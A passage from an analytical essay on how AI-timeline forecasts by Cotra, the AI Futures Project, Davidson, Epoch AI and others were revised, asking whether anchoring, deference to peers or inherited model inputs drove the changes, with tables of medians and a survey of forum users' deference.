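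News about AI played a smaller part. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but Cotra had already given that an 80% chance in her model, so she became only modestly more confident. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, but she was unsure how much weight to give it because she had not followed such results closely. Two things favored a later forecast. She was surprised that companies had not tried harder to sell language models, and new research suggested that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed.

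Most of the ten-year revision therefore came from further thought and corrected facts rather than events after 2020. Under Nordhaus's strict standard, a forecast already uses all the information available, so little of this revision should have remained to be made in 2022. No real forecaster meets that standard, but the revision does imply that the 2050 median was later than the evidence available in 2020 supported, at least by Cotra's own later judgement. Anchoring or a lack of time could have caused the gap.

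### Whether the reasons add up to ten years

Cotra ranked her reasons without saying how many years each was worth, but her 2020 growth rates allow a rough estimate. Together, the rates she had assumed for hardware prices, spending and algorithms brought training closer by between 1.1 and 1.4 doublings a year. Dividing the number of doublings in each correction by that rate converts it into years:

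| Change | Reduction in cost | Doublings | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected price of computation | 9.4 times | 3.2 | 2 to 3 |
| Training examples of 32 seconds instead of 2 hours | 225 times | 7.8 | 6 to 7 |
| Training examples of 1 second instead of 2 hours | 7,200 times | 12.8 | 9 to 12 |

Two hours is a low reading of Cotra's earlier estimate, 32 seconds was the average in her short-example hypothesis, and one second is about the level of GPT-3. Switching completely to either kind of short example, combined with the price correction, would have moved a forecast by about 8 to 15 years. Cotra moved hers by ten years, but she had not switched completely, and the table leaves out feedback and the smaller model that a lower bar might require.

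Her reasons are therefore enough to explain the shift in her median. They might justify a larger shift, but the calculation can't establish that, because her distribution combined several hypotheses and its median depends on how much weight she moved between them. The growth rates also change over time. Once spending stops doubling, the same reduction in cost brings the forecast forward by more years. The two years that passed matter little, because she had given almost no probability to arrival before 2022.

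Cotra kept her assumption that algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years. A reader of her update asked whether she still held it, since newer estimates suggested a doubling every year. Her reasons for the update included faster research in future, but no new estimate of the current rate. The old rate is the clearest case in her record of an input carried over from her own earlier work.

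### Two kinds of pressure

Cotra thought she faced "sluggish updating incentives" that encouraged her to revise her forecasts too little. In her view, a large change would make people think less of her earlier judgement, while keeping some of the old view left open the chance of being right after all. This resembles anchoring on one's own published number, but the cause is concern for reputation rather than the number itself.

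She also described pressure toward earlier dates. Most of her social circle was already convinced that transformative AI would come soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and rarely that they were too early, although she thought almost everyone else in the world would have called them too early. An early date also made her career look like a better choice, and she spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moved fast. She thought the update might have brought her close to the median forecast of the people she saw most.

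These pressures could have cancelled out or left a large error in either direction. Her median of 2040 lies between her old date and her friends' dates, and the number alone can't show whether the evidence or the two groups of people led her to it. Her account is still useful because it rules out the simple explanation that 2050 was the only number influencing her.

### From 2040 to the early 2030s

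By January 2025 Cotra's dates had moved much earlier again. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had forecast when AI would help an AI company's researchers as much as making them all work ten times faster. He gave a 25% chance by January 2027 and a median of January 2030. Cotra replied that her dates were perhaps a year later for the 25% point and one to two years later for the median, which puts them at about 2028 and 2031 to 2032.

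A reader compared this with Cotra's 2020 model, which had given about 5% by 2028, 9% by 2031 and 11% by 2032. Her new probabilities were about five times as high. But Greenblatt's milestone, a tenfold speed-up, is easier to reach than transformative AI, and the 2020 model estimated only when training would become affordable. The reader would have added about two years to get from the speed-up to something like transformative AI. With that allowance, Cotra's median had moved from 2040 to about 2033 or 2034.

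In late 2023, Ajeya Cotra started funding tests of AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. She expected the agents to master the tests in two to three years, but a year later they were on course to do it in one to one and a half. Benchmark progress at about twice the expected speed is a good reason for a large revision, but it doesn't determine a particular date.

Cotra based her date partly on other people's views, writing that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at Redwood and at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She thought they understood the arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the newest systems, which she didn't use regularly in her work. She trusted employees of AI companies less, because some of them had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025 and she found them less rigorous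 about the arguments.

In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Cotra said she had expected to have an AI assistant that booked flights and did simple shopping before agents could do hour-long programming tasks, but no such assistant had appeared. Her intuition was that this might be a sign of slower real-world effects, but she was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that it did not matter. Without this deference, her dates would presumably have been somewhat later. She deferred knowingly, so this isn't anchoring, but it means that her agreement with Greenblatt can't count as an independent forecast.

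Cotra has since joined METR. On 14 January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. She meant that progress would slow by less than 25% if the leading company fired all its technical staff. She gave a 5% chance to AI that beats the world's leading expert in every field.

In the same post, Cotra adjusted a forecast from a starting figure. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. The record was just under five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, then raised her median to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 39 hours by then, so her median was about a fifth of the way from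 the slower projection to the faster one.

Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she now guessed more than 100 hours. This was not a sluggish revision, since it raised her forecast fourfold in one step. But she kept her 10% for automated research. Other forecasters had told her it seemed a bit high, but the new results made it feel about right again. She argued that research also needs judgement and creativity, which AI systems still lacked, and thought full automation was much more likely within three or five years.

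Cotra has erred in both directions, whereas always holding on to an outdated view would have pushed her errors in one. In a forecasting survey for 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated annualised AI revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the survey's organisers recorded about $30.5 billion. Neither of her 2026 posts gives a median year for transformative AI. In a February 2026 interview summarised by Wiblin (2026) in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, she saw a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world would have changed as much as it has since people were hunter-gatherers. Her median had been 2050 in her 2020 forecast, and she now thought the change might be complete by then.

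### The AI Futures Project's dated medians

The AI Futures Project's record is longer than Cotra's and has more reversals. In January 2026 its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collected both men's past medians for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 entries below subtract the shift of about a year and a half that its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported.

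Lifland's median had been about 2050 in July 2022. From January 2024 it ran as follows:

| Date of forecast | Lifland's AGI median | Reason he gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4, and further thought about Cotra's 2022 update | New data, another forecaster |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly the time he spent with people who had earlier dates | Other forecasters |
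| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did better on research-engineering tests | New model, new data |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder | New model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence of AI tools slowing programmers down | Corrected model, new data |
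| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a replacement model | New model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The replacement model, with his own adjustments | New model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in programming by AI agents | New data |

Kokotajlo started from a much earlier date:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Reason he gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
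| January 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | No change | None |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work | Another forecaster's argument |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | He broadly agreed with Greenblatt's view after a conversation | Another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | New data |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None listed | Unknown |
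| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress by AI agents, and a lower requirement | New data, changed requirement |

The group also forecasts when AI will reach a separate milestone, the automated coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It should come before AGI, so its dates aren't comparable with the ones above.

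| Forecaster | Automated-coder median before April 2026 | Median in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Lifland's 2025 forecasts used the superhuman coder, a similar but somewhat more demanding milestone, for which his median in April 2025 was 2030. Switching to an easier milestone would by itself make his coding dates earlier. They still moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, so the change in dates understates how much his timeline lengthened.

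In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier. A reader of that update put Kokotajlo's AGI median less than two and a half years away, or no later than early 2029. The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some forecasters in the group had left them out. A difference of a few months between the April and August forecasts could therefore come from this change in assumptions rather than from new beliefs about AI.

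### New data and changed requirements

The April 2026 revision is the easiest to check, because the group published the inputs it had changed. Its forecasts at the time depended heavily on how fast METR's time horizon was doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both put the doubling time at 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and evaluated several new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

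Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks that he required an automated coder to complete 80% of the time, from three years of a person's work to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple calculation suggests how much each change shortened the forecast. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's automated-coder date was about 46 months away. With a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5, the same progress would take about 33 months, or about a year less. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which takes off another six months. The total of about 19 months is very close to the move from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's full model is more complicated because it includes AI speeding up its own development, but on this estimate Kokotajlo's stated reasons explain the whole revision.

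Lifland's date moved a similar distance, although the update lists no new requirement for him. His automated-coder date was about 73 months away, and a doubling time of 4.5 months would bring it about 13 months closer. He moved it by a year and a half or slightly more, and the remaining months could come from the new models' higher starting point. New data alone could therefore produce most of a shift this large, so Kokotajlo's lower requirement was not the main cause of the group's earlier dates.

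Claude Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, however. Its measured performance supported the faster trend, and his impression of it led him to lower the standard that the trend had to reach. This isn't necessarily double counting, because a model can be more useful than its measured time horizon suggests, but an outsider can't tell how much of the same evidence he used both times. The same problem applies to the lower standard Cotra adopted in 2022. Setting a standard is partly a judgement, and someone who has come to expect AI sooner may find a lower one more reasonable.

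By August the group had added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2 and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so that quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

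Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was longer. This deference moved his date from about November 2027 to about May 2028, a rare case in which the effect of deference can be measured. An outsider who saw only the May 2028 date, which was almost the same as his April forecast, might have concluded that he was clinging to that forecast.

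The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and already had views about the answer. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he settled on his inputs.

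### Looking for partial adjustment

Lifland's April 2025 revision looks like partial adjustment under the formula F = A + k(E − A). His old AGI median (A) was mid-2032. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and adding the one-year gap he used puts AGI at the end of 2029. If E is that date, his move to mid-2031 (F) gives a k of about 0.4.

Lifland had good reason to stop there, since he thought the model might be confused or leave out important factors, and other methods he trusted gave later dates. A critic who writes as titotal soon found several mistakes in the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix most of them and paid the critic $500, though they rejected the central objections. In August 2026 Lifland judged that his own forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder had been more accurate than the model's 2028. His E was never the model's output alone, so a k of 0.4 measures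 how far he trusted the model, not how strongly he was anchored to an old date.

He also doesn't always adjust in the same direction. In January 2026 his automated-coder date was about a year and a half later than the new model's, but his AGI date was about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model underestimated how fast progress would become after coding was automated. If a late anchor explained both adjustments, both should have made the dates later.

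Nordhaus's test regresses each revision in the whole series on the one before. If a bare year is treated as the middle of that year, as the group does, Lifland's revisions from January 2024 to April 2026 moved his AGI forecast earlier by 3, 3 and 1 years, then later by 2 and 2 years, then earlier by 0.5 and 1.5 years. The regression gives a slope of 0.5. In a simple model of partial adjustment, this would mean that each revision closes about half the gap between his previous forecast and the one his evidence supports.

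But the estimate is based on six pairs of revisions and has a standard error of about 0.37. A slope of zero, which an efficient forecaster would have, also fits the data. The intervals between the forecasts were unequal, several of the reasons for the revisions were reactions to successive versions of one model, and the rule that revisions should be unpredictable doesn't strictly apply to medians. His successive revisions do tend to go in the same direction, but nobody could have known from the first three that the next two would reverse them.

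Kokotajlo's dates also moved later for a year, from 2027 at the start of 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, before moving earlier again. Between February 2025 and January 2026 his median moved about two and a half years later. On the constant-hazard model, eleven months of that shift would come from eleven months passing without AGI. Correcting for elapsed time matters much more for him than for Cotra in 2022, because he had put a large probability on AGI arriving in the years that were passing.

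His forecast was 2027 in both January 2024 and January 2025, but the implied yearly chance of arrival rose from about 18% to about 24%. He may have thought the progress in 2024 was enough to justify the increase, or he may not have noticed it.

A published number may also lag behind its author's beliefs simply because publication is slow. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing the scenario in 2024. His median had moved later by publication in April 2025, but shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and the group still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Readers who took the title as the authors' median therefore got a number that was already out of date. The published forecast would look much the same if the authors had instead been slow to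 change their minds.

Other people's views visibly influenced both men. Lifland named Cotra's 2022 update among the probable reasons for his move to 2038, so her influence made his date earlier and further from 2050. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 in the month that Greenblatt published Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), in which Greenblatt halved his probability of full research automation within three years. Cotra had told readers that she also deferred to Greenblatt. When forecasters who listen to the same researcher move together, their revisions are not fully independent.

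Some of them are aware that recording their forecasts could anchor them. One forecaster, while posting a median of January 2032 for AI that makes researchers ten times faster, worried about publishing it, writing "I don't want to anchor myself". The forecaster argued that someone who updates as much as they should ought to shift their estimates and look somewhat incoherent, since their past views will always seem confused later. By that standard, Lifland's reversals in 2025 are a good sign and less worrying than a smooth record would be.

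Lifland and Kokotajlo have not converged, although they share a model, most of their data and many conversations. Their AGI medians were about three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart in January and April 2026. A reader of the August update asked which milestones would settle the difference, and a reply from the group called the situation "somewhat concerning". If both had responded fully to the same evidence and had no other reason to disagree, their medians should have moved closer together. Each may be holding on to his original date, or they may have lasting reasons to disagree about how hard the remaining steps are, in which case the gap will close only when AI systems attempt those steps.

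## Later models built on the report's framework

Forecasters can reject Cotra's date but keep her model, which estimates the year when a project could afford the effective compute needed for a transformative system. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Since 2020, several forecasters have put their own numbers into the model or replaced parts of it, producing dates from the late 2020s to 2043. Any of Cotra's inputs that they kept could still affect those dates.

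### Kokotajlo's version of the spreadsheet

Cotra released her model as a spreadsheet, and Kokotajlo spent a few months reading the report and trying other settings. He kept the equations but was open to changing any of the parameters. In December 2025 he recalled changing them to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030.

His largest disagreement with Cotra was over how much computation a transformative system would need. He later wrote an essay asking whether 12 more orders of magnitude of computation would be enough. It described five systems that people might build with that much, so readers could debate this one input without first learning the whole report.

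Kokotajlo seems to have re-derived his forecast, since he identified the input that mattered most and argued for his own value. But someone who already expected AI to arrive early might also have searched the spreadsheet for a number to change to get that result. He recalled the 2030 figure years later and said it was approximate.

### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up research

In Cotra's 2020 model, algorithms improve at a steady rate without help from AI. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) added the work that AI systems could do before AGI. He defined AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and guessed that training it takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training a system that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value. In his model, as AI systems become able to do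 more tasks, they take over more of the research on chips and algorithms and investors spend more, so effective compute grows faster. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's post described his framework as "inspired by" Cotra's report and building on it, in a section he credited mostly to Kokotajlo. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, he assumed that AGI would come from improving and scaling up existing methods, with no new paradigm. He used Cotra's method to estimate the computation needed for AGI, with a default of 10^36 FLOP using 2022 algorithms.

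One reader of the model objected that Cotra's weighting of the anchors was arbitrary and should have changed with later evidence. The reader put Kokotajlo's setting at 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about three million times lower than Davidson's, and guessed that most AI safety researchers would choose a number within a factor of 100 of 10^31. At the growth rate in Davidson's original settings, about 2.5 times a year, effective compute takes roughly 16 years to grow three-million-fold. This inherited input could therefore matter more than the feedback Davidson added.

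A commenter under Davidson's post predicted that future researchers would "build off it rather than start from scratch". The commenter also advised readers to enter their own values for the five to ten most important variables and leave some of the others unchanged. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it also keeps old inputs in use, because a reader with no opinion about a variable keeps the default, which affects the date as much as a chosen value would.

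### Epoch AI's Direct Approach and GATE

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model released in May 2023, replaced the biological anchors with an estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI based on scaling laws, which describe the measured fall in a neural network's errors as training computation grows. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, described the model as otherwise similar to Cotra's, with more recent data for the other inputs. The default settings gave a median arrival date of 2036 and a 70% probability of arrival by 2050. Epoch presented these numbers as extrapolations of past trends, not as its staff's considered views.

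The date still depended heavily on how fast spending grew and algorithms improved. Hadshar replaced those inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts. Under Epoch's defaults, spending on the largest training run grew by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%, and both groups expected slower algorithmic progress than Epoch did. The median became 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'.

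The experts' result is within about two years of Cotra's date, although the Direct Approach uses none of her anchors. Slow growth rates were enough to produce that result. Someone who saw only the final year could easily have thought it was copied from her forecast.

The Direct Approach and Davidson's model, published in the same year, also used very different rates of algorithmic progress. Epoch relied on a December 2022 analysis in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that computer vision algorithms improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 150%. Davidson assumed roughly 30% a year, close to the 32% implied by Cotra's central assumption of a doubling every 2.5 years.

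Davidson's model calculates its rate from other quantities, although the rate looks like an inherited input. He assumes that research inputs grow by 18% a year plus population growth, and that each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He may have arrived at a similar rate independently from the little evidence available, or accepted those quantities because they gave a familiar result. He may also have chosen them before Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate appeared.

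Epoch later built GATE, a model of how AI automation would affect research and the economy. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE returned to Cotra's method for estimating the computation needed and, like Davidson's model, included a gap between partial and full automation. The share of tasks AI can do and the computation available for experiments and running AI workers determine how much research gets done. A growth equation then calculates how much that research improves algorithms.

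In *GATE review*, Greenblatt disagreed substantially with GATE's modelling choices and thought that different views of the evidence might explain the disagreement. Users who share his objections can enter their own inputs but can't easily change how the model connects them. GATE's users therefore inherit assumptions from both Cotra and Davidson that they can't remove by changing the model's settings.

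### Crox's check of the inputs

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compared Davidson's inputs with more recent evidence. In Epoch's data, physical training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of three. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with about 2.5 in Davidson's model.

Crox also replaced the estimate of the computation needed for AGI. He judged that leading systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had been trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, a system that can automate all tasks needs six orders of magnitude more computation than one that can automate 1% of them. Extrapolating from the 2024 systems, Crox estimated that AGI would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's default.

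He then ran the model with each change separately and with both together. The dates are for full economic automation, the point when AI could do any task that people were paid to do in 2020, at a competitive price and with up to a year to build the necessary tools.

| Settings | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
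| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2040 starting date comes from Davidson's best-guess settings. The 2043 median that Alexander quoted probably reflects uncertainty about those settings.

The second row of the table shows how an inherited input can look like anchoring. A forecaster who accepted Epoch's growth rates but kept the old requirement would have moved from 2040 to late 2034. If both corrections are right, the forecast should have moved to late 2028, so it would have moved a little under half as far as it should have. An outsider could easily blame this partial adjustment on attachment to the old date, when the forecaster just hadn't re-examined the requirement.

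The correction to the requirement is less certain than the correction to growth. Crox admitted that his 2.5% was hard to support with data. He cited METR tests in which AI systems scored about as well as human researchers working for four hours, and interviews in which researchers expected early automation to come mainly from software engineering. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible and explored that range in three scenarios, which gave dates from 2026 to about 2035, with a mean of 2030.

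Crox also kept some of Davidson's inputs. He doubted the shape of the curve that relates effective compute to the share of tasks automated, and would have preferred a smoother one. But he left it alone because changing it had little effect on the forecast date and keeping it made his results easier to compare with Davidson's.

### How much one growth rate can matter

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives different growth figures from Crox's. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year and that it had actually grown 10.7 times a year. But he also gave 3.6 as the measured growth of physical computation, and multiplied it by 3.0 for better algorithms to get roughly 10.7. One of these two uses of 3.6 may be a mistake. Crox's figure of 2.5 for the old forecasts fits better with Cotra's 2020 inputs, which imply growth of 2.1 to 2.6 times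 a year.

A simplified example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose AGI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in 2020, which is Alexander's rough figure for the distance. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is:

Years = 12 / log10(g)

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
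| 2.5 times | Crox, for Davidson's original inputs | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | Alexander, for Cotra and Davidson | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | Alexander, for actual growth | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12 times | Crox, for actual growth | 11.1 | 2031 |

The correction moves the date by about 10 years with Alexander's figures and 19 with Crox's. The first row's exact match with 2050 is partly luck, because Cotra's growth rates changed over time and she used a wide distribution of requirements instead of one number.

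Most of the difference comes from algorithms. If algorithmic improvement rises from 30% to 200% a year while spending and hardware prices stay on their old paths, effective compute grows about 5.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and the wait falls from 30 years to about 16. A mistake in a growth rate matters so much because it compounds. This one grows to about 4,000-fold after ten years.

In Davidson's full model, correcting all the growth rates moved the date by only about five years. His model already has investment and AI-assisted research accelerating as AGI approaches, which probably offsets some of the slow start. The simplified example leaves out this feedback, so it exaggerates the effect.

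The measured rate of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to the future. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the improvement to a few changes, especially the switch from an older network design to the transformer in 2017 and 2018. The transformer's advantage also grows with scale, so no single multiplier can describe it. Crox noted that Epoch had few data points and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data.

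Many recent forecasts take this rate from Epoch. Epoch built the Direct Approach, GATE and the website for Davidson's model, and Crox used Epoch's measurements for his corrections. If Epoch's estimate is too high, several of these forecasts are too early for the same reason. They agree on dates well before 2050 partly because they rely on some of the same evidence.

### What the AI Futures Model kept

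The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their 2026 forecasts, keeps the idea of effective compute but has no biological anchors. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon to the level required of an automated coder, then simulates how AI speeds up the remaining research on the way to AGI. Davidson's model and GATE also include this feedback from automated research.

The table shows what each model did with Cotra's inputs. The dates are for different events, so a gap of a few years between them means little.

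| Forecast | How it sets the requirement | Growth rates | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Six biological anchors | Cotra's own | About 2050 |
| Kokotajlo's spreadsheet | His own estimate | His own | About 2030 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's method | His own, with algorithms close to hers | 2043 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Scaling laws | Newer trends | 2036 |
| Crox, 2025 | Share of AI research already automatable | Epoch's | Late 2028 with both corrections |
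| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Time horizon of an automated coder | The group's own | December 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2035 (Lifland) |

Kokotajlo has described his group's models as building on Cotra's. A critic in the December 2025 dispute said that they were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and that he was giving credit in the wrong place. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, makes a similar point about Kokotajlo's earlier work, arguing that his main improvement was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation needed. According to the reply, that estimate was the hard part, so it is unclear how much of Cotra's contribution remains.

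The two sides could agree on most of the facts. Davidson, with Kokotajlo's help, had already traced his framework to Cotra's report in a 2023 post, before the later argument. But borrowing ideas from Cotra doesn't mean that a forecast's dates still depend on her numbers. Changing her anchors would move Davidson's forecast, because he used her method to set the requirement, but not the AI Futures Model's, because its requirement comes from the time horizon. The critic is right about that input, and Kokotajlo can still reasonably credit Cotra for the structure.

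A model that keeps the report's structure can mislead even when all its inputs are new. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that AI progress sped up because models began to compute for longer when answering. It estimates that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, forecasts based on when training computation will cross a threshold may be tracking the wrong quantity. A commenter replied that longer answers soon cost more than hiring people, so training should remain the main source of progress. The AI Futures Model is less exposed to this problem because it uses time horizons, which measure what a system can do regardless of how it does it.

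### Whether the intuition or the model came first

The December 2025 dispute began when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked for corrections to his account of Open Philanthropy's history. In the discussion, Kokotajlo said he had changed Cotra's spreadsheet and got 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, its users didn't admit that "the intuition comes first" and they then looked for parameters to fit it.

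Kokotajlo wrote that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, rather than the reverse, though he found the cause hard to identify exactly. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, but he still considered a model useful for expressing and refining intuitions, and sometimes for changing them. He promised to make the role of intuitions clearer in future releases.

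Another participant defended the method by comparing it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Drake's original inputs gave anything from a thousand to a hundred million, but the participant saw no error in the equation. They thought Cotra had put bad numbers into a reasonable model and that the natural response was to correct the numbers.

The comparison addresses only part of Yudkowsky's objection. A model should give different dates for different inputs, but a sound equation is no evidence of how a user chose the inputs.

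In 2026, Alexander had a similar exchange about Cotra's own inputs. A reader of his retrospective suspected that social pressure had largely settled her date in advance, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over that input because only one suitable study existed. The reader answered that her 2022 update listed about five other changes that made the date earlier, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that the model could have produced an earlier date in 2020, but not that Cotra avoided one on purpose.

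Dated records could help settle Kokotajlo's case. If he expected AGI around 2050 before opening the spreadsheet and around 2030 afterwards, with no other large news in between, his account would be more likely. If he already expected it around 2030, Yudkowsky's account would be more likely. Saved versions of the spreadsheet would also show whether Kokotajlo stopped changing inputs once the date looked right.

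The commenter who praised Davidson's model suggested trying to make it match one's intuition and seeing how hard that is. If the model gives 2050 only with a growth rate that the data contradict, it constrains the user's forecast. If several ordinary-looking settings give 2050, the user's prior view has more influence on the forecast.

Researchers could also adapt the randomized anchoring test to spreadsheets, giving some modellers a default requirement of 10^31 FLOP and others 10^36. If they asked each modeller to guess a date beforehand, they would see how closely the finished model followed that guess.

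## Readers and funders who deferred to the report

Readers who adopt a date from a forecast, unlike forecasters who build models, leave no inputs for others to check, so the simplest way to find out whose dates they rely on is to ask them. Sam Clarke did this in October 2022 with a survey that anyone could answer. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported the answers of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

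### Whom forum users named

Clarke asked respondents whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their own "inside view", or independent impression. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone lower down, or more. Respondents therefore named Cotra about four times as often as anyone below that second group, or more.

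Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed slightly, but the tiers stayed the same.

Some of these people have closely related views, so Clarke then combined Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report into one Open Philanthropy group. Based on the tiers, Karnofsky and Christiano each had at most half as many mentions as Cotra, and the report had at most about a quarter as many, so the group's total could be at most a little more than double hers. This total counts mentions, and one respondent could account for several.

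If a person listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, much of what they learned from the three could have come from one analysis. The three did not all give the same date, however. Karnofsky's median in 2021 was about 2060, and Cotra's had moved to about 2040 two months before the survey.

The respondents were volunteers, and Clarke doubted that they represented forum users in general, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines. The survey also recorded only the order of the names, so a respondent who gave Cotra nearly all the weight would have given the same answer as one who put her slightly ahead of two others.

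Clarke was surprised that so many people named themselves, and suspected that people with their own views had been keener to take part because having your own view is "cool". Another commenter thought anonymity would not remove this bias, since people are uncomfortable admitting even in private that they have no view of their own. The commenter suggested reading the results as a record of whom people claim to defer to. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how closely they must examine a borrowed argument before it counts as an independent impression, and they probably used different standards.

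Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people on the list deferred to the more popular ones, so the true amount of deference could be even larger. Respondents named Metaculus and the large surveys of AI researchers less often than he had expected. He thought this was sensible, because predicting AGI isn't an AI researcher's job and many answers to those surveys had been inconsistent.

### Views that seemed independent

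One reader of the results thought they had probably answered "inside view", but could not remember. Looking back, they found that this view was largely confusion, disagreement with other people's methods and an unsystematic weighing of other people's forecasts. It also included strong intuitions about AI progress picked up from the people around them. They traced much of it to Cotra's forecast of 2040 and 2050 and Kokotajlo's forecast of five to seven years, and said they would have given both less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

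This account comes closest to admitting anchoring among those from the survey's readers. The person says that two numbers they knew influenced them more than they consider justified, and they had not noticed this while forming their view. The numbers influenced them in opposite directions, so if Kokotajlo's forecast had the stronger effect, the person's date could have been too early.

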